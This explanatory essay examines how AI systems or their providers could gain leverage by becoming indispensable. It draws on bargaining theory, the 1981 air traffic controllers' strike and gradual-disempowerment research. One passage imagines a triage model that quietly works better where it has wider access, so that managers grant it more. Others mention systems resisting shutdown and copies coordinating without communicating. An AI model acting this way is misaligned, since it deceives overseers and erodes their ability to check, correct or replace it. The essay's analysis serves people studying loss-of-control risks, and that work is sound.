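# How AI systems could gain power by becoming indispensable

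## What does it mean to gain power by becoming indispensable?

An AI system, or the company behind it, can gain power over people without attacking or tricking anyone if those people come to need the system so badly that they would rather make concessions than lose it. Writers on technology have described this possibility for at least 25 years, though often only briefly before turning to more dramatic scenarios. It has become less abstract now that hospitals, banks and ministries rely on outside companies' AI models for some of their daily work.

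A hypothetical network of ten hospitals gives one AI model three jobs: booking appointments, triage (deciding which patients need a doctor first) and billing insurers. Parts of this arrangement already exist. Epic, an American company that sells patient-record software to hospitals, also sells AI tools for billing, scheduling and note-taking. In March 2026, Epic's *Real Results Right Now* reported that more than 85% of its customers use its AI. At one of them, Summit Health, staff accept 92% of the AI's drafted responses unedited, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents*.

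Regular use of this kind is *reliance*, which means any routine use of an AI system for a task, whether or not people could do the task without it. A high adoption figure measures only reliance. Ochsner Health, another Epic customer, reported that an AI assistant for patients had saved its call-centre staff more than 1,000 hours over ten months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. That is about 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job, so Ochsner could hire somebody to do the work if the assistant became unavailable.

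*Dependence* begins when losing the system would cause serious loss because no good alternative is ready. Suppose the invented network has let most of its billing clerks go and cancelled its old scheduling software. Without the model, it would face weeks of missed appointments and unpaid claims while it recruited and retrained staff. *Indispensability* is extreme dependence, where an essential function cannot continue at a tolerable level without the system. The degree of dependence on the same model can vary by job. The hospitals can manage for two weeks without sending bills. But if the nurses who used to sort emergency patients have left, and the emergency rooms have taken on more patients than the remaining staff could sort by hand, the hospitals may not get through a night without the model's triage.

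None of this is power yet. *Leverage* is the ability to win concessions because the other side would lose by refusing, and it becomes visible when someone makes a demand. At the next renewal, the company that supplies the model might triple its price or ask for the right to train on patient records, and the hospitals might agree because they would lose more by refusing. A supplier can have leverage even when it is far from indispensable, since a network facing one very expensive month will pay something to avoid it.

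### The off switch stays where it was

In the hospital case, the chief executive knows what the system does, holds the contract and can end it at any time, but now has more to lose by ending it. Other ways of gaining power take away the administrators' control or mislead them. A hacker who takes over the hospitals' computers locks them out, a coup replaces the people in charge, and a threat of violence frightens them into obeying. Deception leaves them in charge but hides the reason they have to act. A system might combine these routes, for example by exaggerating how hard it would be to replace, but it can gain power by becoming indispensable even if everyone tells the truth.

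*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis of how safeguards could break down, includes a short passage on human dependence that separates the technical ability to stop a system from the practical ability to do so. An organisation may keep its legal authority and its physical access to the machines and still find it hard to intervene, because it has nothing workable to put in the system's place. Sienicki and Sienicki do not regard this weakening of control as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know the work and tested procedures for changing over all make an interruption less disruptive. For them, a nominal right to withdraw a delegation is not enough; people must be able to reverse it in practice. The passage is conceptual and has no measurements behind it, but it suggests measuring which patients still get treated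 when a hospital's AI model is switched off for a weekend.

People may also leave a system running for reasons that have little to do with need. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method safety engineers use to study accidents, describes controllers who see that a system should go offline but won't shut it down. A shutdown might disrupt infrastructure, or make a firm lose revenue or its edge over competitors. Powerful investors might object, and managers who have staked their reputations on a project might be unable to admit that it has gone wrong. The paper calls all of these dependency. In the stricter sense used above, the disruption counts, and so does the lost revenue if it is large enough. Embarrassment does not, because a minister who keeps a bad system to avoid it could still do without the system.

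Common definitions of "loss of control" over AI fit the hospital case badly. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects such definitions from legislation and research. One, from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, lists systems that act against their instructions, exceed their intended scope or subvert shutdown mechanisms. The hospitals' model does what the hospitals bought it to do, so an inspector who looked only for disobedience would find nothing wrong in the ten hospitals. The report leaves human disempowerment out of scope because of its "uncertain nature", which is defensible in a report about preparing for emergencies.

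### How the idea developed

The idea is older than today's AI industry. In April 2000, Wired (2000) published an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, that quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In the passage, people hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make, and they cannot switch the machines off because doing so "would amount to suicide". The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) pointed out that the passage was Kaczynski's and that Joy's own main worry was destructive self-replication.

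A quarter of a century later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on national security, presented the same idea and explained it by competition, a mechanism mostly missing from Kaczynski's passage. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran the data company Scale AI.) Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind firms that do, so refusal stops being a real option. Under the heading "Self-Reinforcing Dependence", the paper describes AI systems starting with emails and administrative chores, moving on to complex projects and whole departments, and eventually managing supply chains too large for any person to follow. Once AI sets the pace of business, a firm needs more AI just to keep up.

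Hendrycks and colleagues call the later stage "Irreversible Entanglement." Essential infrastructure and markets can no longer be separated from AI without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills they would need to take over again. They compare this with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The off switch still exists, but pressing it would cut off people's livelihoods. They extend the argument to armies, since a force without AI would be outmatched. They stress that AI's power in this scenario builds up through small decisions, each of which saved time or money, rather than through a seizure or coup. At the end of the chapter, they compare this structural loss of control with two other kinds, one in which somebody deliberately unleashes a dangerous system and one in which automated AI research accidentally gets out of control.

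This is a forecast, without a named example of a firm or army that has gone through it. It also treats two kinds of harm from giving up AI as one. An army that gives up AI while its enemies keep it is worse off relative to them, but that disadvantage would shrink if they all gave it up together. A hospital that gives up AI after losing its triage nurses is worse off whatever other hospitals do. Agreements between rivals could in principle address the army's problem, but the hospital would still need nurses.

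The comparison with power grids supports the claim that people may be unable to switch AI off, but not the further conclusion of Hendrycks and colleagues that effective control ends up "in the hands of AIs". A city cannot live without its grid, yet the grid does not control the city. A company that owned the only power station might, because it could make demands in return for electricity. Dependence on AI becomes power over people only if somebody or something can use it to make demands, or can steer decisions that people no longer check.

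In July 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, described three dangers of AI to an audience of bankers and regulators, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). Two were an enemy misusing superhuman AI and a system resisting shutdown. The third was a version of the worry about indispensable AI, in which models become "so ingrained in society", and so much smarter than people, that people have to rely on them without understanding them, and society drifts in a strange direction "without a drop of malevolence from anyone". Altman's examples were young people who feel unable to make any decision without ChatGPT and, further off, a president who can do no better than take a model's advice without understanding its reasoning.

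Those examples concern deference more than dependence. The president could still govern on worse advice, as every president so far has done. Deference becomes dependence only if worse advice has become ruinous, perhaps because rivals are taking better advice. Altman also hinted at that pressure when he recalled a customer who thought it riskier not to adopt AI, because an established bank could not compete with a new one that used it for everything. This is a secondhand account from someone who sells AI, but it describes the mechanism in *Superintelligence Strategy* from a business's point of view.

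*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how states could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, extends the argument from firms to governments. It treats widespread dependence as a political obstacle because the more the economy, the military and daily life run on AI, the more visible the harms of restraint become, even if the dangers of carrying on are larger. Public enthusiasm could strengthen this obstacle, and anger over lost jobs or misuse could weaken it. The study's preferred form of restraint would limit the development of new systems while letting people go on using existing ones. Hospitals that rely on AI would avoid the emergency of losing it, but they would remain just as dependent on it.

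### Who would hold the leverage?

These accounts give different answers, often without saying so. There are three candidates, and the hospitals could be in trouble with any of them.

The *provider* is the company that trains or supplies the AI system. It exerts leverage through ordinary business matters such as prices, contract terms and access to data, and it may also receive political favours from a government that cannot let it fail. The provider can have this leverage even if the AI is perfectly obedient, but loses it once customers can switch to another company's model.

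For the *AI system itself* to hold leverage, its own behaviour, rather than its provider's decisions, would have to make good service conditional on something. The triage model might work well only while the hospitals gave it access to systems it did not need for triage. This would take much more than a strong market position. The system would need goals beyond the task, a way to withhold its work, and a provider unable or unwilling to retrain or replace it. The last condition could be met because the provider may itself be unable to do without the system.

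The hospitals could also depend on *AI as a whole*. Suppose they could change models overnight, with five companies bidding for the contract. No single company or model could extract much from them, but they would still need AI because they would have no clerks or triage nurses. No single party holds the power that results from this kind of dependence. It comes closest to what writers call gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces their labour and judgement step by step, without a takeover.

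Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. A provider's market share does not show whether its model would exploit its position. A laboratory test in which a model resists shutdown is evidence about that model's behaviour, but not about whether a hospital would struggle to replace it. The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's Claude is mainly evidence about a company and its customer, and cannot show whether the Pentagon could manage with no AI at all. A remedy for one problem can also make another worse. If hospitals can change providers easily, each provider has less power, but giving more work to AI also feels safer, so hospitals may come to depend more on AI as a whole.

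### How a bank or a ministry reaches a model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Few companies train them, because training takes specialised chips, vast amounts of data and more money than most organisations have. The companies that do, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called *providers*. A *cloud host* rents out computers in its data centres so that customers can run software on them, including AI models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are large cloud hosts, and Google is also a provider.

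The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply of generative AI into five layers, from bottom to top: chips, cloud services and other computing infrastructure, training data, trained models, and the applications people see. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found that the market for specialised chips was the most concentrated of the five.

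Few companies operate in every layer of the AI supply chain. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) found that Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Amazon were active in most or all layers. OpenAI and Anthropic were at the frontier of model-building but had only a limited presence in the markets for chips and cloud services, though both were building capacity through partnerships. So even a provider that is indispensable to its customers may be unable to operate without a cloud host, and a demand on the hospitals could start with a company not named in their contract.

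Banks seldom train large models of their own. According to the Financial Stability Board, the cost and the shortage of specialists often leave them to choose between an outside model and no generative AI at all. A bank's software usually reaches an outside model through an online interface or a tool on a cloud host's platform. If the model is closed, the provider keeps the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, and the bank may have to stay on the provider's or the host's infrastructure. A bank can instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, where the company that trained it cannot shut it off, but the bank then needs the hardware and staff to run it. UK financial firms have come to rely more on outside suppliers, which implemented 33% of the firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. But in October 2025 the Board judged that financial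 firms still made limited use of generative AI in their critical functions.

The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, shows how this arrangement works for a ministry. It answers questions from official guidance, using an Anthropic model that runs on Amazon's Bedrock platform inside a government account, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, published by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT). Anthropic trains the model separately and receives none of the questions, according to the *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*. The government therefore controls the account and the data, but it didn't train the model and doesn't own the computers. Its engineers built the service so that they can switch to newer models, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). This keeps the service from getting stuck with an ageing model, though it will always need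 a model of some kind. The public is less dependent, because people could read the same guidance on the website if the chatbot failed.

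## When does being needed give someone power?

A threat to switch off GOV.UK Chat would win very few concessions, but the same threat to the ten hospitals would win far more once their triage nurses had left. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the American sociologist Richard Emerson explained this kind of difference by how much someone has at stake in a thing and how easily they could get it elsewhere.

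Emerson defined A's dependence on B as directly proportional to A's investment in goals that B can help or hinder, and inversely proportional to the availability of those goals without B. The cost of using an alternative counts against it. Power is the amount of resistance on A's part that B could overcome. The central claim joins the two:

Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

This power becomes visible only when B asks for something A would rather not give. It also belongs to a particular relationship, so in Emerson's view, calling someone powerful is meaningless unless we say over whom. An AI provider can have great power over the hospitals that use it and still have to accept whatever terms its cloud host offers.

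Being hard to replace may matter more than doing important work. Emerson thought the scarcity of good pitchers, more than the importance of pitching, was decisive in making baseball teams value pitchers above centre fielders. By the same reasoning, a routine billing model that only one company can supply may give that company a lot of power, while a triage model that five companies could supply gives each of them little, even though patients' lives depend on it.

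Each side usually depends on the other to some degree, and Emerson called the difference between their power the "power advantage". When two parties depend heavily and equally on each other, neither has the advantage, but each still has a lot of power over the other. A start-up that earns all its income from one hospital network is in this position if the network needs the start-up just as much.

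Emerson thought that unequal relationships were unstable, and used an example about children to explain why. Two children have only each other to play with. Then a third moves in nearby and befriends one of them. That child now has a choice of playmates and slowly comes to dominate the other, who still has only one. The weaker child can restore the balance in four ways: lose interest in playing together, find other friends, make the stronger child value the friendship more (by looking up to them, say), or join with the newcomer in dealing with the stronger child together. Emerson's historical example of this last approach was organised labour.

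The hospitals have the same four options. They could take fewer patients and so need less triage, find a second supplier, become a customer the provider is proud to name, or bargain jointly with every other hospital that uses the model. They could also come to mind the provider's demands less, which Emerson called "cost reduction" and treated separately. Managers who persuade themselves that patient records were never very private will find it less painful to hand them over, but they will be just as vulnerable to the next demand.

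Emerson drew mostly on research into small groups and offered no single measure of dependence. Economists who studied commercial contracts examined much the same problem and measured dependence in money.

### Better terms before the deal than after it

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, imagined a printing press that its owner installs for one publisher at a rent of $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and another $4,000 a day to pay for, so the owner just breaks even. The only other publisher who could use the press where it stands would pay at most $3,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and push the rent down almost to $3,500, gaining nearly $2,000 a day, because the owner will still do better to accept than to rent to the other publisher.

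The publisher is exposed too. If no other press is available at short notice, the owner can ask for more than $5,500, perhaps by inventing breakdowns or maintenance bills that would be hard to disprove in court. Economists call this the hold-up problem. An investment that is worth much more with one partner than with any other leaves the investor open to worse terms later. This can happen without a monopoly, since dozens of press owners may have competed for the contract, and the winner gains this power only after moving in.

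Oliver Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), explains how many bidders for a contract become a handful by the time it comes up for renewal. This happens partly because people learn skills on the job that are useful only with their current partner. Six companies might bid to supply the hospitals' model. Five years later the staff know one system's quirks, the records software connects only to that system, and the billing clerks have found other jobs. The other five companies can bid again, but to switch, the hospitals would have to pay for the move as well as the model.

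A long contract gives limited protection to a customer who can't wait for a court to enforce it. Klein and colleagues pointed out that a press owner can still frighten a newspaper publisher by threatening to remove the press in breach of contract, because the newspaper would lose money every day the dispute lasted. They noticed that newspapers generally owned their presses. Book publishers generally did not, since a book can wait and a press anywhere in the country can print it. Similarly, the hospitals could sue over unpaid bills if billing stopped, but a ruling would come too late for emergency patients if triage stopped.

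Anyone can exploit this only a limited number of times. In another example from the same economists, a farmer has spent $300,000 on a peach crop that will sell for $400,000, and expects to pay $45,000 for the picking. The pickers form a union and demand $390,000. After paying $5,000 for transport, the farmer would keep $5,000, which is better than letting the fruit rot. The union can do this only once, because the farmer will not make the same investment again. Similarly, a provider that made extreme demands of one hospital network after the clerks had gone might profit that year, while other hospitals learned to keep their clerks.

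Researchers had run more than 800 tests of this branch of economics by 2006, and Williamson reported that the results broadly supported it. It mainly predicts which work firms keep in-house and which they buy from others, so the tests are better evidence that firms guard against a squeeze than of how much a squeezed customer pays.

### What refusing would cost a hospital

Suppose an AI service is worth 100 a year to a hospital after it has paid the current price, and the hospital's best alternative is worth 90. If the provider asks for more, refusing would leave the hospital 10 worse off, so it should concede no more than 10. How much it concedes depends on both sides' nerve, patience and skill. If they split the 10 equally, the provider gets 5. The same split would give a very different result if the hospital had much better or worse alternatives.

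| The hospital's situation | Value of best alternative | Loss from refusing | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and skills kept, no rival provider | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| Staff and skills lost, no rival provider | 30 | 70 | 35 |
| Staff and skills lost, equal rival that costs 8 to switch to | 92 | 8 | 4 |
| Staff and skills lost, all providers acting in concert | 30 | 70 | 35 |

When the hospital loses its staff, its concession becomes seven times as large, although the AI is no better than before. Adding an equal rival provider more than reverses this increase, so a hospital with two providers and no staff concedes slightly less than one with its staff and a single provider. But the rival doesn't make the hospital any less dependent on AI as a whole. If every model failed at once, the hospital would lose 70 a year, and nobody could tell that from the modest price it pays.

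If the providers act together, the hospital loses the rival's offer and its best alternative is again worth 30. In Emerson's example the weaker child formed a coalition to restore the balance, but here the stronger side has formed one, which makes the imbalance worse.

The table assumes that the provider loses nothing if the talks fail, perhaps because another customer would take the same computing capacity at the same price. Suppose instead that the provider makes a profit of 20 a year from this hospital and could not replace the business. If the two sides split everything at stake evenly, the provider gets half the difference between the hospital's loss and its own, which is half of the power advantage. The hospital that has lost its staff and has no rival provider to turn to then concedes 25 rather than 35. The hospital that kept its staff would lose 10 if the talks failed and the provider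 would lose 20, so the hospital can win a price cut of 5.

### Max Weber's objection

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society*, that being needed does not by itself give a group power. He thought nobody could infer from a state's growing need for civil servants that they were gaining political weight. Some socialists had drawn the same inference about industrial workers. Weber replied that if indispensability were decisive, slaves should have held power in every economy where they did the work that free people shunned.

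The bargaining account can answer part of this objection. An enslaved person who refused to work risked a beating, sale or death, while the owner risked losing some labour. On this account, even an owner who badly needed the harvest had more power, because the enslaved person stood to lose more. But the account takes each side's fallback as given, whereas slaveholders controlled the fallback of the people they enslaved and made it terrible. Klein and colleagues observe that employers in a modern economy have to rely on contracts with skilled workers because laws against slavery prevent them from owning a worker as they might own a press.

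Weber wrote that people cannot replace an administration once it exists, and that chaos follows if it stops. But he also thought it would readily work for anyone who gained control of it. An occupying army need only change the top officials, and when Bismarck resigned after years of running the German government, he was surprised to find his ministers carrying on unconcerned. The benefit of an indispensable administration therefore goes to whoever commands it. A widely used AI model that simply does as instructed is like Bismarck's ministers, and its provider is in the position of whoever commands them.

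Officials also have some power of their own, because they know more than the people they serve. Weber compared a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert. Bureaucracies protect this advantage by keeping what they know secret. When Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. They could leave that one job undone while keeping the state running, so they did not need to go on strike.

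Rulers countered their officials' power by using experts to check other experts. They could also replace a troublesome official with someone waiting for promotion. Other things being equal, only officials with money of their own could risk losing their posts.

### The air traffic controllers' strike

In 1981, American air traffic controllers tried to use their indispensability against the federal government. About 14,000 commercial flights a day depended on their work. Their union, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO), had held repeated slowdowns and sick-outs since 1968, and one day of slow work at Chicago's O'Hare airport in 1980 cost the airlines almost $1 million in extra fuel. By then the controllers had one of the best retirement schemes in the country, according to *More Than a Labor Dispute* (Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz). In 1981 they asked for much more,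 including a $10,000 raise for every controller and a 32-hour week. The demands would have cost an estimated $770 million in total, and the government offered $40 million. It later improved its offer, but 95% of the union's members voted against the settlement, and nearly 13,000 controllers walked out on 3 August.

Federal law banned the strike, and every controller had signed an oath not to take part in one. Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported that President Ronald Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return. He then dismissed the roughly 11,350 who stayed out. One striker said afterwards that he had thought Reagan was bluffing, but two days before the strike Reagan had written in a *Diary Entry* (1981) that anyone who walked out would lose their job and not get it back.

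Most planes kept flying during the strike. Because of the union's record, officials and airlines had prepared detailed plans long before it began, according to the ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*. About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers took over, and airlines halved their peak-hour schedules at major airports. On the third day, Reagan told reporters in *Remarks at a Meeting With Congressional Leaders* (1981) that traffic was at about 75% of normal. In *Air Traffic Control System*, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board put capacity at 75% to 83% of the pre-strike airline schedule and judged that the reduced system could be run safely.

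The strikers had expected the government to have almost no fallback. The government also made it harder to stay on strike. Judges fined the union up to $1 million a day, prosecutors pursued indictments against 75 controllers, and some union leaders went to jail. Within four weeks, more than 45,000 people had applied to train as controllers, so the government had a queue of applicants like the one Weber described.

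More than four years after the government defeated the strike, the GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986) found that the system still had far fewer fully qualified controllers than before the strike and relied very heavily on overtime. The congressional auditors believed that it was less safe, despite the aviation authorities' assurances. The controllers had been right that they were hard to replace, but they lost because the government could tolerate a worse service for longer than they could go without their jobs.

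The controllers also had few allies. Most airline pilots did not support the strike, and the public sided with the government. Butterworth and colleagues cite the labour scholar Harley Shaiken, who contrasts the controllers with janitors. Janitors' work takes less training, yet employers have found them harder to replace, because they built alliances with other unions and with local communities before going on strike.

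A much smaller absence can do serious damage when a system has few spare staff. During a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, air traffic controllers had to work without pay, and some stayed away. The Federal Aviation Administration already had about 3,500 fewer controllers than it wanted (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), and even a few absences caused problems in some places (Fortune, 2025). The agency ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports. The cuts stood at 6% as Congress moved to end the shutdown (Yamat, 2025), though that timing does not prove that the absences ended the shutdown.

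### What leverage requires besides need

The other side's need sets a ceiling on what anyone can extract. To extract any of it, the holder of the leverage also has to meet some further conditions:

- *The holder can withhold the service or vary it.* Frederick's officials did this while still going to work.
- *The holder can survive doing so.* An official with a private income could risk dismissal, but the controllers had no comparable protection.
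- *Others who could do the work do not step in.* This takes coordination unless there is only one supplier. The strike failed partly because thousands of qualified people kept working.
- *The other side can neither coerce the holder nor outlast it.* Slaveholders used coercion. The US government used fines and prosecutions against the controllers, and could also wait.

The provider of a closed AI model can cut off a customer, raise the price or quietly send the customer's requests to a cheaper and weaker model. A hospital would find it hard to prove that triage had become slightly worse, just as the publisher would struggle to disprove the press owner's claim that the press had broken down. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware avoids this risk, much like a publisher that owns its press.

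A provider with thousands of customers can survive losing ten hospitals. The damage to its reputation might hurt it more, because its other customers would see what happened and could start keeping more staff in reserve. A dispute with its cloud host would be much harder to survive.

Coordination between providers is harder, because a rival has a strong incentive to take on a customer that another provider is pressuring, and competition law generally forbids companies from agreeing not to compete for each other's customers. But so few companies train frontier models that they might all impose similar terms without any agreement, by watching what the others do.

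The hospitals can do little to coerce or outlast a provider, since lawsuits are slow and their fallback may not last the night. Larger customers can make better threats. Klein and colleagues conjecture that the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller won discounts from the railroads by threatening to build a pipeline beside the tracks, a threat that a small oil producer could not credibly have made. A large government could threaten to train its own model. It can also pass laws, levy fines and prosecute executives, so a provider will usually have less leverage over a government than over a hospital. But punishing a provider does not get the withheld work done. Reagan could dismiss the controllers because he had thousands of other people who could guide aircraft. A government whose tax office could not operate without one company's model might win every case against that company and still be unable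 to collect taxes.

Most of these conditions would be harder for an AI system to meet than for its provider. If the system did have aims beyond its task, varying the quality of its work would be safer for it than refusing to work. Everyone would notice if a triage model stopped working, but they might not notice if it deliberately worked slightly better where it had wider access, especially after the nurses who could have checked its judgements had left. Managers who saw better results where the model had wider access might then grant it more access without being asked.

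An AI system would be in a poor position to survive being found out. It runs on computers that other people own and pay for, and its provider can go back to an earlier version or install a different model. Employers and slaveholders could frighten people into working, but those people still wanted something else. A provider can try to change the model's aims by retraining it, though retraining does not always have the intended effect.

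An AI system might coordinate better than people do. In the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, about 2,000 controllers never joined, and 1,650 strikers went back when Reagan threatened to dismiss them. Copies of one model share the same weights, so if one copy does its best work only on some condition, the others will probably do the same in similar circumstances, without communicating. A hospital could not solve the problem by asking for another copy, but it could turn to a different company's model or an older version, as the government turned to its supervisors.

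The hospitals cannot retrain the model and may be unable to outlast it, so the model's leverage would depend largely on whether the provider noticed the problem and could fix it. If the provider's engineers could no longer build a replacement without the model's help, the provider might not dare to take it offline.

If a hospital lost every model at once, there would be nobody it could pay to get them back, unless the providers, or many different AI systems, had begun to act together as what Emerson called a "collective actor".

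## How could an AI system come to hold such leverage?

When the ten hospitals first install their triage model, it gives nobody leverage over them. The nurses still work there, the old software still runs, and the chief executive could cancel the contract the next day. Leverage can build up later through a series of decisions that each look sensible. The process has six steps, which can overlap, and an organisation may stop partway through.

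### From a good purchase to a system nobody removes

Organisations usually start using AI because it does a job better or more cheaply. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* gives the example of Google, which in 2016 used an AI system from its subsidiary DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns to halt the development of ever more powerful AI, though the essay represents only its author's views.) People soon come to expect such improvements. The essay describes a hypothetical hospital that used to save 100 lives a week and saves 200 with AI. Nobody blamed the hospital for the lower figure before, but a director who now proposed removing the AI would be proposing to let 100 more people die every week. Removing the AI has become harder, even though the hospital still has the staff and skills it had before.

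People then build other things around the system, which produces lock-in. Drawing on economic history, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences points out in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that lock-in often owes less to technical superiority than to money already spent, settled routines and the advantages of using what everyone else uses. American railways had more than twenty incompatible track gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to make one of them the standard. The hospitals' software and routines settle around one model in the same way. If a health regulator has certified the triage procedure with that model in it, switching to a different model may require a new approval.

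Users can also become dependent on an AI system because of the data it holds. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies Emerson's theory of dependence to AI systems that remember their users. An assistant that has kept track of a manager's commitments and preferences for years is hard to leave if the manager can't take that history to another provider. But AI also makes some switches easier. The MIRI essay acknowledges that AI is getting better at converting old data and rebuilding old software, tasks whose difficulty once kept firms on outdated systems. Better software won't make regulators work faster, though, or give users a history that the provider refuses to export.

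Meanwhile, the alternatives disappear. The hospitals stop hiring triage nurses, and companies that lost the contract may stop making a rival product. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an extreme loss of skill. In the model, people's rate of learning depends on how much skill they still have, so a population with almost none recovers extremely slowly. A society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to regain it. That estimate comes from equations, not observation, and real hospitals could recruit nurses abroad, bring some out of retirement or teach new ones from textbooks. The model's other main result, which is easier to believe, is that people's skill may hold up while AI improves and then collapse once AI passes a threshold, so a small upgrade could do far more damage than earlier ones.

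The work may also become too fast and too plentiful for people to check. The MIRI essay compares two investment firms with equally good AI. One employs a team to study every recommendation before acting on it. The other follows the recommendations blindly and can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day, so it earns far more, provided that the AI really does trade better than people. (If the AI is faulty, the second firm will lose money just as quickly.)

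*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes the same temptation with a formula for what each user gains by delegating:

U = P(n) / C + r × n

P is the success rate, C is the effort required, n is the number of people who delegate, and r is the benefit each user gets from each additional user. Under the model's assumptions, P falls as n rises because unnoticed errors spread and people lose the ability to judge results.

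This can trap people even if r is zero. In a hypothetical billing office, each clerk's score is their success rate divided by their effort. A clerk who checks the AI's work gets 98% of bills right with two units of effort, and so scores 49. A clerk who doesn't check gets 95% right with one unit, and scores 95. If everyone stops checking and the success rate drops to 60%, not checking still scores 60, which is higher than 49, so no clerk has a reason to start checking again even though 40% of the bills are now wrong. This way of scoring suits billing better than triage, where no amount of saved effort makes up for a missed heart attack.

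By this time many people would lose something if the system were shut down. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies' staff, the firms that serve them and others whose livelihoods depend on the industry's growth. Together with AI entrepreneurs, they would have the money and political power to defend AI. The MIRI essay gives a historical example of how quickly opposition to a shutdown can form. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. As the essay acknowledges, a real danger would be a much stronger reason for a shutdown than a tribute, but people would accept that reason only if they agreed that the danger existed.

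In the last step, people defer to the system's terms, or its provider's, before anyone has made a threat. The hospitals' managers might drop a plan to invite rival bids every year because they expect the provider to dislike it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which models how AI advice can reduce a person's control, connects this to two definitions of power from political science. Robert Dahl defined A's power over B as A's ability to get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep options from coming up for debate. The managers' abandoned plan fits the second definition, and a researcher would find no threats or concessions in the correspondence.

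### When nobody steers

All of this can happen without anyone wanting it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for this in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. People keep some control over society deliberately, they argue, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They argue that society also serves human interests because it needs people to function, and that AI could remove that need.

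AI would take over people's jobs and then business decisions, so people would lose both their wages and their say in the economy. AI systems would also produce more and more of the culture that people read, watch and discuss. Cultures have so far had to keep their people alive and productive in order to survive, but that check weakens once machines do the work. States have likewise needed their citizens' labour and taxes. A government that could get both from AI would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and officials might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Each change would make the others worse, since money influences political decisions, which in turn affect how money is distributed.

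The reverse of the hospital case is that, by Emerson's reasoning, workers and citizens lose power as employers and governments stop depending on them. Weber's objection that need alone does not confer power applies here too, so the argument has to make the weaker assumption that people who are no longer needed find it harder to keep their influence.

The economics blog post *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) calls Kulveit and colleagues' argument one of the smarter ones but finds it unconvincing. It points out that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, but that societies hardly ever unite this way against anyone except extreme criminals. It adds that AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude against people, and that cheap copies of good models should spread ownership widely. The objection about collusion mostly doesn't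 apply, because Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that AI systems coordinate to gain power. An employer can replace a clerk with software without any such coordination. The objection about cheap copies is stronger because wide ownership would weaken every provider, although it wouldn't make the clerk's work valuable again.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the people who own capital. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them and give the money to people. People with money would also decide which culture sells. The result could be extreme inequality, but some people would still be in charge. The author also questions why the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and governments would let competition take their power when they could see it coming and had truthful AI to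 advise them. The author guesses that a future in which AI does what its makers intend and everyone loses power anyway is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

In a comment under the notes, Jan Kulveit replied that property and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them, so the argument relies more on the state just when the state needs citizens less. He also doubted that formal authority guarantees real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how it is spent. Another commenter objected that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so the English kings' loss of power looks more like a takeover than a slow drift.

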